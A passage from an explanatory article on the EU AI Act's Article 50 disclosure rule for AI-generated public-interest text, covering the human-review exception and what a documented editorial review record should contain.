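Both arrangements set their own standards for review, and those standards now matter under EU law for some published text. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, organizations and professionals must disclose that they used AI to generate or alter text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission, the article applies from August 2, 2026.

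Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and economic developments open to public debate. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. The rule would not cover an internal briefing on buses, but an AI-generated briefing that a city in the EU posted on its website would probably need a label.

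The publisher can omit the label if two conditions hold. The text must have undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or organization must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule doesn't make review compulsory, since a publisher can also release unreviewed text with a label. (A separate exception covers some uses in law enforcement.)

Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and checks its facts. Editorial control means that an editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. A spelling check, an editorial policy, an automated review or a quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content is not enough. A naive agent's self-check therefore wouldn't qualify, however thorough.

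The exception also ends if AI makes a substantive change after the review. If an official approved a three-page briefing and then asked an agent to cut it to two pages, the official would have to review the new version or label it. This requirement is sensible because models in DELEGATE-52 often damaged text they had no reason to change.

In one of the European Commission's examples of adequate review, a public official approves an AI-generated safety warning before an agency sends it out. Under the Commission's guidelines, approval is not enough if the official hasn't checked the warning, but readers can't tell from the published text whether the official did.

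### What would prove that a review took place

The person or organization with editorial responsibility has to be publicly identifiable, so readers know whom to contact. Publishers can use professional standards or an approved code of practice to help show that they meet the conditions. The law firm William Fry concludes that organizations will need documented editorial workflows that name who is responsible.

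A name and a date would show who accepted responsibility, but not whether that person checked any facts. South Africa's draft AI policy had cabinet approval, and it still cited research that didn't exist. A more useful record would contain:

- the exact version that the reviewer read;
- the reviewer's name and relevant expertise;
- the claims checked, with the passage or calculation used for each;
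- the corrections made and the doubts that remained;
- any change after approval, and whether AI made it.

For the bus briefing, an entry might read, "1.60 minutes: recalculated from the operators' data, correct; Sunday services not included." An auditor could repeat that check, but not if the entry said only "approved."

The architecture workflow already keeps part of this record, because its history links changes to the reviewers who requested them. But if a reviewer requests no changes, the history looks the same whether the draft was good or the reviewer never read it. In the education pipeline, the agent's own checks would not count as human review under the guidelines, and the operator's approval would count only if the operator had the relevant knowledge and had checked the facts.

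Someone can also fill in a detailed record without doing the work. Organizations could test for this by planting known errors in some drafts, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and removing any that remain before publication. If reviewers caught 15 of 20 planted errors, the organization could estimate that they catch roughly three quarters of similar errors in ordinary work. To test whether reviewers notice omissions, it would also have to delete required content from some drafts, such as the section on Sunday services.
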